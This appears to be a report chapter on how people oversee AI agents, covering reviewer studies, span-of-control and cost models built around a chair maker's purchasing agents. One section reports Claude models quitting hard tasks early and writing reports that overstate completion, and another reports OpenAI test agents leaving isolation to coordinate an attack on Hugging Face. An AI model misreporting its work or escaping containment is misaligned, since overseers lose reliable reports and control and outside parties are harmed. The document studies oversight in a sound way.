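Most agents leave a trace, which is a log of their plans, actions and results, often with screenshots. The trace may contain everything a reviewer needs, but it is usually far too long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a team of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. If each of the chair maker's daily orders left a record that long, reading them all would take 100 hours a day.

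*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested how well people find mistakes in such records. In its first study, twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once with an agent that uses a web browser. They could watch the agent, change its plan or take over, but five of ten finished attempts to collect a website's tuna recipes were wrong, as were ten of twelve attempts to calculate the saving from annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

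The researchers then tried shorter displays on twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with ticks for those it had met.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
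|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. But people's explanations suggest that the display mattered too. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. People can easily see from a flowchart that a plan is sensible, but it's hard to tell whether the agent carried out one of the steps badly.

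For the last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace and recruited twelve new people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the original display and four with the new one. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the original display and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small improvement came entirely from accepting more correct answers.

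People found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. The display also seems to have made them more confident when they were wrong. Those who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original. With so few participants, both differences are uncertain, and the time saving could be due to chance.

The display may have contributed to the false confidence by repeating the agent's own claims. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, a green tick appeared beside that requirement. A dashboard for the chair maker would have the same weakness if it ticked "labour audit" because the supplier manager said so. The tick should come from the auditor's register instead.

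The list of assumptions was more promising. Six of the twelve people who tried the shorter displays praised it, and two of them used it to find errors. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent had assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. A purchasing report could state that the agent assumed a supplier makes its own springs. The executive could question that in seconds, but might never find it in a trace.

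### The right answer by the wrong method

Checking results alone has a different weakness, which is that a faulty method can still produce an acceptable answer. Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

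A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by treating one supplier's quote as the market price. If the quote happens to be typical, the firm pays a fair price. An executive who judges the agent by its results will then trust it more, even though the next quote may not be typical.

A person can review the method without reading everything. The lead researcher on the agent-testing project, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, used a graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes a few seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. Similarly, an experienced buyer might compare the factory address on a delivery note with the address on the audit certificate.

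Such checks also miss some errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame of the video, and Ryo's graph would still look right. Passi and Singh studied a few cases in depth, so their work shows how these errors happen but not how often.

### How experienced users review agents

Software developers have more practice at supervising agents than most people. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed seventeen developers in July and August 2025, sixteen of whom used agents several times a week.

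They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many put their effort into preparation, setting limits on what the agent could touch, drafting a plan with it, and splitting the work into pieces small enough to test separately. The small pieces may be why they felt little need to watch. When an agent went off course, some found it easier to stop it and start again than to correct it.

Reviewing the finished code was harder, because there was a lot of it and the developers had not written it. Any correction could change other parts of the code, which then had to be reviewed again. One developer still read and approved every line of software that other teams relied on. Others saved time by checking the plan instead of the code, by trusting code that passed its tests, or by skimming. Some relied on the agent most for work they knew least about, including one who had released a feature in Go, a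 programming language they had not known a month before.

These shortcuts may be a reasonable use of limited time, but each fails in a predictable way. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on developers' accounts of their own habits, so nobody knows how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the seventeen developers, like the researchers, worked at Microsoft.

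An executive who supervises purchasing would be safer copying the preparation than the shortcuts. Before the agents contact anyone, she can set spending limits, agree on a plan and divide orders into parts that can be checked.

### When the agent has a name and a job title

How carefully people check work may also depend on who they think did it. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said that their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In an experiment about a week later, managers had twenty minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers told some managers that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, some that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and some that the drafts came from a human employee called Alex.

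Across all 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome in those organisations | Labelled "AI tool" | Labelled "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Managers who requested a further review | 50% | 72% |
| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
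| Share of responsibility they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their objections that were justified. The human label did not lower this score, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the drop. Wiles and colleagues think calling an AI an employee shifts real authority to it, because managers feel they are supervising someone else's work rather than signing off their own. Asking for a further review also passes the checking to another person.

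This is interesting but weak evidence. The draft is preliminary, and if 23% of the managers in the experiment came from such organisations, only about 60 of them saw each label. The descriptions also differed in other ways. Managers read that they had recently started using the AI tool but that ALEX-3 had reported to them for six months, so they may have trusted ALEX-3 more because they had worked with it longer. Still, the precaution Wiles and colleagues suggest is easy to take. A firm that puts an agent on its chart should put the name of a responsible person next to it.

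### Reports that oversell the work

The agents' mistakes described so far were accidental. Reviewing is harder if agents also tend to describe their work too favourably. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is one researcher's account of working with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher found that on large or hard-to-check tasks the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished. Their reports listed at length what they had done and left out or played down what they had skipped. The models were most likely to skip tricky parts where it was hard to tell whether the work was complete. Some write-ups also convinced other AI agents assigned to review them.

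The researcher guessed that training had rewarded the models for appearing to succeed at tasks that are hard to grade, and did not think they were deliberately sabotaging the work. The researcher ran agents for long periods on unusually difficult tasks, which probably made the problem more common. They gave a 70% chance that this behaviour would be much reduced within a year on tasks like these, but expected similar problems to persist in work that even experts find hard to assess.

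In the chair maker's department, an optimistic report could become less accurate as it passes up to the executive. A worker agent that has found an audit certificate but not opened it might write "audit confirmed", and its manager agent might then write "all suppliers audited". One remedy is to ask agents directly whether they completed all their instructions. The Redwood researcher found that a model that had not finished usually reported this when asked. The executive could require every report to answer that question and list what the agents did not do.

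### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". It argues that a person who has to approve a stream of fast, complicated actions gets tired and starts approving by habit, while the agents do the work that used to keep the person's skills sharp. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, when she wrote that a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare cases that need one. The paper adds that developers may train future agents on people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, those agents will learn to write smooth reports.

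The studies above support the first part of this argument. People missed errors even when they had the full record, and developers replaced thorough review with shortcuts. But none of the studies followed the same people over time, so they can't show that anyone got worse. Passi also co-wrote both the interview study and the laboratory fieldwork study, which makes them less useful as an independent test of the argument.

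In Wiles and colleagues' study, under the "AI tool" label, managers in organisations with AI agents on their charts scored 0.44, and other managers scored 0.49. This gap may not reflect a decline, because the organisations with agents were larger and their managers less senior, and either difference could explain it. Experience had probably made several developers better at some parts of the job, since they had learned which mistakes to expect from their agents.

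Mitchell and colleagues support their claim about lost skill with research on earlier automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents take actions rather than return results for someone to judge, and that agents' abilities are changing faster than people can adjust. The claim is therefore plausible but unproven for people who supervise agents. A good test would follow two groups of reviewers for a year, have one group regularly do some of the work without AI, and compare how many errors each group caught.

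### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities, when they were supposed to be working in isolation. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

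The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. OpenAI had formal authority over the agents throughout, but for the week after the attack ended, it lacked the information it needed to use that authority.

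Investigators could learn a lot afterwards. METR concluded, for example, that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Following the message board live would have been much harder, because one person spending ten seconds on each message or file would need more than 190 hours. But an alarm can go off whenever agents that are supposed to be isolated communicate at all, without anyone having to read the messages. The chair maker's executive could use the same kind of alarm to detect any contact between her agents outside the channels she has approved.

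OpenAI's response included a pause in training, announced in August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. A pause gives people time to find out what happened, but they still need better monitoring before they restart training.

### Testing the reviewers

Firms routinely test their agents, and they can also test the people who check them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends planting known errors among the items awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. The chair maker could plant a duplicate invoice, an expired audit certificate and an order from a supplier that uses an unaudited workshop. Software would have to block the planted items even if a reviewer approved them.

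If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their success rate is 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they also catch 35 real errors in the same period, and real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, then there were about 50 real errors and about 15 got through. Subtle errors are harder to plant, so this estimate will often be too optimistic. Reid and colleagues therefore also suggest having people judge past cases with plenty of time, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

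Reid and colleagues also recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each approval and how often they overrule the agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it is a warning sign when reviewers spend less time but approve just as much, or when they spend no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones.

Override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers rejected 6% of orders in January and 2% in June. If 8% of orders were faulty in both months, the share of faults that reviewers caught fell from 75% to 25%. But if they caught 75% in both months, the agents had improved, and the share of orders that were faulty fell from 8% to under 3%. The firm can tell which happened by planting a known number of errors and checking how many the reviewers catch.

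The firm can then use the results to limit each reviewer's load. For example, if reviewers catch 75% of planted errors when they handle 40 orders a day, 72% at 80 and 45% at 160, the firm should keep them near 80. Reid and colleagues recommend separate limits for different levels of risk. When the work exceeds a limit, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent and reverse its actions, since otherwise they cannot act on the problems they find.

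Another test comes closer to measuring real authority. Reid and colleagues suggest choosing a finished piece of work and asking a reviewer to explain what happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. A reviewer who approved a contract but cannot answer these questions probably relied on the summary.

All these measures can backfire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their numbers. If the chair maker paid a bonus for each rejected order, reviewers would reject good orders. The executive should also take the tests herself, with someone else planting the errors, because she makes the final decision on the largest orders and the hardest value choices.

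## How many agents one person can direct

If the executive can handle only so many decisions a day, the number of agents she can direct depends on how many decisions each one sends her. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano formalised this in a model of the firm called the knowledge hierarchy. In this model, workers attempt every problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more. Alfred Sloan, who headed General Motors, described his job similarly in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) quotes Sloan and adds AI agents to Garicano's model.

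### The formula

In the model, a worker solves a share *z* of problems alone. Each request for help takes the expert a fraction *h* of the time that a worker spends on one problem, whether or not she knows the answer. With *n* workers, requests take up *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) of her time. She has none left when this reaches 1, so her span of control is

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

For a person who directs agents, *h* is the time the person spends on each referral divided by the time an agent spends on each task. Suppose each of the chair maker's worker agents spends fifty minutes on a task, solves 90% of tasks alone and refers the rest to the executive, who spends five minutes on each referral. Then *h* is 0.1 and her span is 1/(0.1 × 0.1), or 100 agents. In an hour, 100 agents finish 120 tasks and refer 12 of them, which takes her the full hour.

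Raising *z* increases the span most when *z* is already high. Going from 50% to 60% increases the span from 20 to 25, while going from 90% to 99% increases it from 100 to 1,000.

Faster agents reduce the span. If they work ten times as fast, a task takes five minutes, *h* rises to 1, and the executive can direct only ten of them. Those ten still finish 120 tasks an hour and refer 12 of them to her, so the amount of work she can direct has not changed. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how much work she can direct. Faster agents get more done under her direction only if they also refer a smaller share of tasks or ask questions she can answer more quickly.

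### Waiting, instructing and wasted referrals

An executive with exactly 100 agents would have to answer questions without a break. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) notes that its formula leaves out queues and idle time. Both matter in practice because questions arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where questions arrive at random and vary in how long they take to answer, the average wait is 20 minutes with 80 agents, 45 minutes with 90 and 95 minutes with 95. As the number of agents approaches 100, the wait grows without limit. If the executive wants to keep the average wait to about 20 minutes, she can direct about 80 agents.

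Good scheduling of agents' questions helps when many tasks share one person. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with 48 such tasks, their pairwise policy had a 59% lower simulated cost than always asking about the most urgent task. It also used 5.1 fewer human answers than a version that ignored the queue, because agents looked for more of the information themselves.

Researchers who study how people supervise robots use an older measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can keep usefully busy. In its simplest form, it is the average time from when a robot needs attention until it next needs it, divided by how long the operator spends on it each time. The chair maker's agents each need five minutes in every 500, so their fan-out is also 100. Unlike the newer measure, fan-out counts the time an operator spends instructing and checking a robot as well as answering its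 requests, because a robot left alone for too long may run out of instructions or drift off course.

That extra time can matter more than the referrals. If the executive also spent two minutes writing instructions for each fifty-minute task, she would spend an average of 2.5 minutes per task, and her span would fall from 100 to 20. Manager agents can take over much of this writing. Switching between agents also reduces her span. If she wrote no instructions but needed two minutes to remember what an agent was doing before each five-minute answer, her span would fall from 100 to 71.

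Some referrals waste her time because she can't solve them either. In *The Turing Valley*, AI is better than people in one area of knowledge and worse in another, and a problem may need both. Suppose the executive can't answer four of her 12 hourly referrals, perhaps because they concern customs law. If the agents learned to handle those four, they would refer 8 tasks in every 120, and her span would rise to 150. She would still handle 12 referrals an hour, but she could help with all of them. Ide and Talamàs conclude that AI progress can make human time more valuable even as fewer problems need it. If the agents instead learned to handle problems she could already solve, her span would also rise, but she would be unable to solve a larger share of the remaining referrals.

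### Mistakes that nobody refers

The formula counts only problems that agents notice and refer. Suppose the agents complete 80% of tasks correctly, refer 10%, and get 10% wrong without noticing. The executive still receives 12 referrals an hour from 100 agents, so the formula gives the same span, but the department also produces 12 wrong results an hour. If the agents never asked for help, the formula would give an unlimited span.

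A high number of agents per person may therefore not be a good sign. Trinh and colleagues found that some models ask few questions because they don't notice what they don't know. A firm that counted only the questions agents refer to people would wrongly conclude that such a model needs very little supervision.

Checking finished work sharply reduces the number of agents one person can direct. If the executive spent five minutes on every result that the agents had not referred to her, every task would take her five minutes, and her span would be ten. If she checked one in ten of those results, her span would be about 53, but she would not see nine in ten of the mistakes that the agents had missed. Automatic checks can find some of these without taking her time, but only if somebody has anticipated them.

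In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) add such mistakes to Garicano's model. The AI in their version sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and only someone who knows the subject can catch them. They find that as AI improves, the number of junior staff per senior expert first falls and then rises. At first, AI does the juniors' routine work, so the firm needs fewer juniors but about as many experts. Later, the firm employs juniors who know more and refer fewer questions to the experts, so it needs fewer experts too. This ratio counts the people under an expert, not agents, so it doesn't forecast how many agents the executive can direct. But it suggests that a firm should not remove supervisors as soon as it adopts AI, because it may need them most while the AI is only fairly good.

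### Attention that AI cannot remove

Even if agents referred almost nothing to the executive and made few mistakes, each might still need a little of the executive's time. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, divides the attention a manager gives each subordinate into a routine part, which AI can shrink, and a floor, *f*. The floor covers consequential decisions where nobody can easily test the alternatives first. For example, a newspaper could have AI write its everyday short items, but an editor would still decide whether to publish a disputed report.

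If the floor *f* is above zero, the span can never exceed 1/*f*. In one of Farach's illustrations, each subordinate at first takes 30% of a manager's time, so the manager can direct three. With a floor of 6%, better AI can raise that to at most 16. With no floor, the span would keep growing as AI improved.

Duties that take the same time however many subordinates there are reduce the executive's span, but they don't limit how large it can get. If she spends two hours of an eight-hour day setting goals and keeping herself informed, her span falls from 100 to 75, but halving the share of referrals would still double it to 150. These duties do matter a great deal for the cost of oversight.

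Farach assumes the floors rather than measuring them, and writes mainly about people managing people. The same limit may apply to a person directing agents, but this is untested. Some evidence suggests that such decisions are hard for AI. Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues in which models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. Training improved the models' scores, however, so the benchmark does not show that the floor is permanent.

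For the chair maker, the floor probably depends more on the number of consequential decisions than on the number of agents. Starting fifty more agents to search the same market for springs doesn't create fifty new questions about working conditions, but starting fifty to buy in a country where the firm has never traded may create hundreds. Stating the ceiling as a number of agents would be misleading in both cases.

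Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, predict that AI will lead to flatter hierarchies and wider spans. Their result depends on the cost of AI rising no faster with skill than the cost of people. Farach cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 American public companies, which had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. That fits the prediction, but a firm can remove a layer even if its remaining managers then supervise poorly, and Farach notes that the data do not show any manager's limit.

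### Can AI managers widen the span?

A layer of manager agents would let the executive direct more agents only if it could settle problems that the worker agents can't. If it settled 90% of what they refer, only 1% of tasks would reach her, and her span would rise from 100 agents to 1,000. In Ide and Talamàs's 2025 model, it would settle none, because every AI agent has the same knowledge and a worker agent refers only problems beyond that knowledge. A firm would pay for the manager agents' computing time and get nothing, so no firm in the model uses AI in both layers. Firms instead put AI under a more knowledgeable person, put it over less knowledgeable people as an adviser, or let it work alone.

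Yet real firms put AI managers over AI workers, and this can make sense because their agents differ from the ones in the model. Two copies of the same AI can have different information, since each has its own context window. A worker may refer a question about delivery dates to its manager only because it doesn't have the production schedule. The manager has the schedule and can answer at once, even though it is no more capable.

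Besides answering questions, real managers also divide up work and combine the results. The model leaves this out because it gives each problem to one worker. The supplier manager splits its search by region so that twenty workers can search at the same time, then compares what they find. This can save days even if the manager never solves a problem that a worker couldn't.

The agents may also run on different models. Ide and Talamàs show that if several AI systems need similar amounts of computing power, firms will use only the best one, but they may still use weaker ones that are much cheaper to run. Suppose a cheap model costs €1 per attempt and solves 80% of tasks, while an expensive one costs €10 and solves 95%, including everything the cheap one can do. Trying the cheap model first and referring its failures to the expensive one solves the same tasks as using the expensive model alone,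 but costs an average of €3 per task (€1 plus a fifth of €10) instead of €10. This works only if the cheap model can detect its own failures. In Liu's software experiments, the strong model directed the work from the start, but the saving also came from leaving some of the work to a cheaper model.

The original result still applies where the workers lack ability or judgement rather than information. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent and the agent acting as its chief executive, for example, ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. How much a layer of manager agents widens the human executive's span therefore depends on why the workers refer decisions upward. Suppose that out of every 100 referrals, 60 arise because a worker lacks a fact that another agent has, 25 because the task is too hard for the workers' model, and 15 because the decision involves value choices that the executive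 has not settled.

- Manager agents on the same model could settle the 60, which would raise her span from 100 to 250.
- Manager agents on a stronger model might settle 85, which would raise it to about 667.
- To reach 1,000, she would also have to write rules that settle a third of the value choices.

Her span would also reach 1,000 if the manager agents made five of those value choices themselves. She would then be directing more agents but deciding less, and the span alone would not show this.

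### How many agents can work together

An executive with time to direct 100 agents may still do better with fewer, because large groups can be hard to coordinate. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate two kinds of ability in a model of firms made up of people, AI agents or both. Competence is how well members do their tasks. Coordination is how well they work with one another. Output per member rises at first as a firm grows, because members can specialise. Eventually it falls, because everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. In their worked example, the best size is

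m = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

where *y* is the members' average coordination score. A group of people with a score of 0.75 should have six members. AI agents that match the human average of about 0.78 work best in groups of about seven. At 0.95 the best size is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, a larger group always produces more per member, so there is no best size.

More competent agents produce more at every size, but the best size stays the same because the formula for it does not include competence. Making purchasing agents better at reading contracts is therefore no reason to put more of them on one negotiation.

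Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think today's agents are still fairly poor at coordinating. They cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to what single agents can do over long periods. But they see reasons why AI might eventually pass the threshold of 1. Copies of one model can hand over all their working files without summarising them, and have no careers to advance.

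An example in their model includes two human coordinators, who are poor at both coding and writing but help everyone else work together. If AI becomes much better at tasks but no better at coordination, the coordinators earn more than the human specialists. If AI becomes very good at coordination, some coordinators lose their jobs.

The numbers come from a formula that the researchers chose for illustration and call a little ad hoc. The model also has no internal hierarchy, so it can't show how many agents should report to one person. Still, it separates the limit on how many agents can work well in one group from the limit on how many one person can direct. If groups of seven did work best, the executive could divide 100 agents into about fourteen groups with separate suppliers and budgets. The groups would have less to discuss with one another, but someone would have to make sure that two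 of them didn't order the same springs.

### What people do now

Most people who use agents seem to direct very few at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's system for coding and other work, had three or more agents running at the same time at some point each week, which leaves a large majority who never reached three in a given week. Codex users are also a select group, making up 17.3% of the people using OpenAI's products through business accounts and fewer than 1% of those using personal accounts in the four weeks to mid-June 2026.

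Some of the heaviest users have so many agents working in parallel that the agents' combined running time exceeds 24 hours in a day. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, say the most intensive users inside the company delegate, monitor, review and coordinate several streams of work.

Two other trends in the study could let one person direct more agents. First, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Longer tasks allow a person to run more agents if each task still needs only one or two interventions, though a longer task also contains more decisions. Second, the share of users who relied on "skills", reusable sets of instructions for a particular kind of work, rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in mid-June. With a skill, a person doesn't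 have to explain the same procedure every time.

Brian Elliott, a former executive at Google and Slack, told a columnist in The Irish Times that he had heard people say engineers should use ten agents at once. He called that a massive mental load and said he had learnt to run no more than two or three. His limit is one person's experience, but participants who ran three tasks at once in an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also struggled. Nobody in the experiment ran one task at a time, so it can't show how much of their difficulty came from divided attention.

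Familiarity with agents does not seem to remove the problem. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues, which found Anthropic employees juggling competing requests from agents and building tools to sort them.

These reports are hard to reconcile with the far larger numbers that AI companies announce, such as the 10,000 or so agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at OpenAI. But the figures measure different things:

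| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more agents, for over 10% of Codex users | The most agents a person had running at once during a week | How long they ran together and whether the person checked the results |
| Two or three agents, for Elliott | The number one person feels able to follow | How much they get done and how many mistakes he misses |
| 3.1 workdays of agent effort per human workday, in OpenAI's research organisation | Total agent work divided by total human work | How many agents ran at once and who supervised them |
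| About 10,000 agents, on the Navier–Stokes problem | Every agent in one project | How many people were involved and how many agents each dealt with |

A person who starts three agents usually gives each one a task. In a project with thousands, software or other agents start most of them, and a person may read only the best results. That can be reasonable in mathematics, where failed attempts do no harm if someone can check the one that succeeds. Checking only the best results would be unsuitable for buying gas springs, because every order commits the firm to paying.

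The number of agents a person directs can be a poor measure of their workload. One engineer might be fully occupied by three agents that each need five minutes of attention in every fifteen, and another by ten that each need six minutes in every hour. A third might have a hundred agents and little work because he never looks at what they produce.

To compare these arrangements, a firm would need to know how much human time each task takes, including instructions, answers and checks, and how many mistakes get through. The executive could record the time herself. If she spent 30 hours over two weeks on 1,800 tasks, she would average one minute per task. If each task took an agent 50 minutes, her span would be 50, before allowing for queues. A new model that finished the same tasks in half the time would cut her span to 25, unless each task also took less of her time.

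## What happens when human oversight becomes the limiting cost

A minute of the executive's time per task seems cheap when each task uses several dollars of computing. If computing falls to ten cents per task, her minute becomes the larger expense, and better chips will not make it cheaper. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can add significant costs and undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work by themselves.

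### Three different limits

People who call oversight a bottleneck may mean a fixed cost, a cost per review or a shortage of hours, and each needs a different remedy.

Some oversight work stays the same however much the agents do. Someone has to set goals, keep the rules up to date and stay informed about the business. The amount of this work per task falls as the number of tasks grows.

Each human review costs money. If people check one task in twenty, doubling the tasks doubles the reviews, so growth does not reduce the review cost per task.

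People suited to oversight also have limited time, and a firm can't always buy more of it. Training a reviewer may take months, and the firm can't hire someone else to decide what an executive wants. As the firm grows, it uses up these people's time faster.

### What one task costs

The average cost of a task is

F/N + a + r·v

where *F* is the fixed cost of oversight, *N* the number of tasks, *a* what the agents cost per task, *r* the share of tasks that people review, and *v* the cost of one review.

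Suppose the chair maker opens an American office whose agents complete 100,000 purchasing tasks a year. Fixed oversight costs $200,000 a year, and the agents cost $1 per task. People review 5% of tasks, and each ten-minute review costs $10 at $60 an hour. The average task then costs $2.00 for fixed oversight, $1.00 for the agents and $0.50 for reviews, or $3.50 in total, of which 71% pays for people.

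If the agents become ten times cheaper, the total cost falls only to $2.60, and the human share rises to 96%. If the agents were free, the total would still be $2.50.

The formula does not include the limit on a reviewer's hours. The office's 5,000 reviews take about 833 hours a year. One reviewer with 1,600 hours could do 9,600 reviews, enough for 192,000 tasks. Beyond that, the office has to find another reviewer, check a smaller share of tasks or let work wait.

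### How much faster the work can get

Amdahl's law describes a similar limit on speed. If a share *h* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast.

Suppose a purchase used to take ten hours of work, and people must still do one hour of it. If agents do the other nine hours' work ten times as fast, the purchase takes 1.9 hours, which is about five times as fast as before. If they do it a hundred times as fast, the purchase is about nine times as fast. Even if they did it instantly, the purchase would still take an hour, so ten times as fast is the limit. Hiring more people would let the firm handle more purchases at once, but each would still take at least an hour.

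Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They draw on work by Jones and Tonetti, in which automation causes explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link" in production. Catalini and colleagues think human oversight will be the last weak link and would hold growth back even if AI did 99% of the work. But if people did the remaining 1% at their old speed, Amdahl's law would still allow production as a whole to go up to a hundred times faster, so the economy could change enormously even with oversight as the bottleneck.

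The law also assumes the human share is fixed, but a firm can change it. When oversight costs are high, a firm can grow, review less, hand the reviewing to AI, or accept slower work. The table shows how each option would affect the American office once its agents cost $0.10 per task.

| Response | What changes | Cost per task | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $2.60 | 96% |
| Grow | The office handles 1,000,000 tasks a year | $0.80 | 88% |
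| Review less | People review 1% of tasks | $2.20 | 95% |
| Hand review to AI | AI does the 5,000 reviews at $0.20 each and passes a tenth of them to people | $2.16 | 95% |
| Accept slower work | Tasks wait until a reviewer is free | $2.60, plus the cost of delay | 96% |

Growth saves the most here because the fixed cost is the largest expense. But growth also increases the temptation to review less. Reviewing 1% of tasks instead of 5% saves $0.40 per task at any size, which is 15% of the small office's cost per task and half of the large office's.

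### Growing to spread the fixed cost

Economists have long asked why one giant firm does not produce everything. Hadfield and Koh think the usual obstacles to a firm's growth come from human nature. People communicate slowly and can't put everything they know into words, and most of them dislike work, so someone has to monitor them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk.

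Costs may also fall as a firm with AI agents grows. The firm can use data from the agents' work to improve them, and can copy each improvement to every agent. People pass on experience too, but Hadfield and Koh expect agents to keep learning from amounts of data that would overwhelm a person. Skills may also carry over between industries, so agents trained to buy springs may need less training to buy timber.

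Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one of a few large firms operating across many industries. In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh also say that large firms do not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not necessarily harm consumers.

None of these arguments relies on the fixed cost of oversight. Hadfield and Koh ask only how much efficiency a firm would lose by having to keep people in the loop. The cost formula therefore gives firms a separate reason to grow, though a weaker one than it first appears. Growing from 100,000 tasks to a million cuts the office's cost per task from $2.60 to $0.80, but growing to ten million cuts it only to $0.62, because reviews still cost $0.50 per task. The fixed cost may also rise as the firm enters new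 countries, because its executive must learn new laws and make new value choices. If the fixed cost doubled while the office grew to a million tasks, each task would cost $1.00 instead of $0.80.

A small firm could also share some of the fixed cost instead of growing. *The Headless Firm* (2026) points out that AI makes it cheaper both to buy outside services and to coordinate work inside a firm. A specialist that serves many clients can spread the cost of retraining and evaluating its agents across all of them. If $150,000 of the American office's fixed cost went to this work and ten clients shared it equally, the office's fixed cost would fall from $200,000 to $65,000, and each task would cost $1.25. The office would still have to set its own goals and check the specialist's work. The paper predicts that AI will make some firms larger and others smaller, depending on how quickly knowledge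 in their field goes out of date.

The evidence so far suggests smaller workforces. Imas and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Koning in which start-ups built around AI employed 25% fewer people than similar firms founded at the same time. They also cite Ord's estimates, which imply that doubling the number of AI agents in a group raises its output by only 39% to 60%, not counting the value of finishing sooner. In their own model, firms may shrink at first, as each manager does more with agents, and become very large only if agents get much better at working together.

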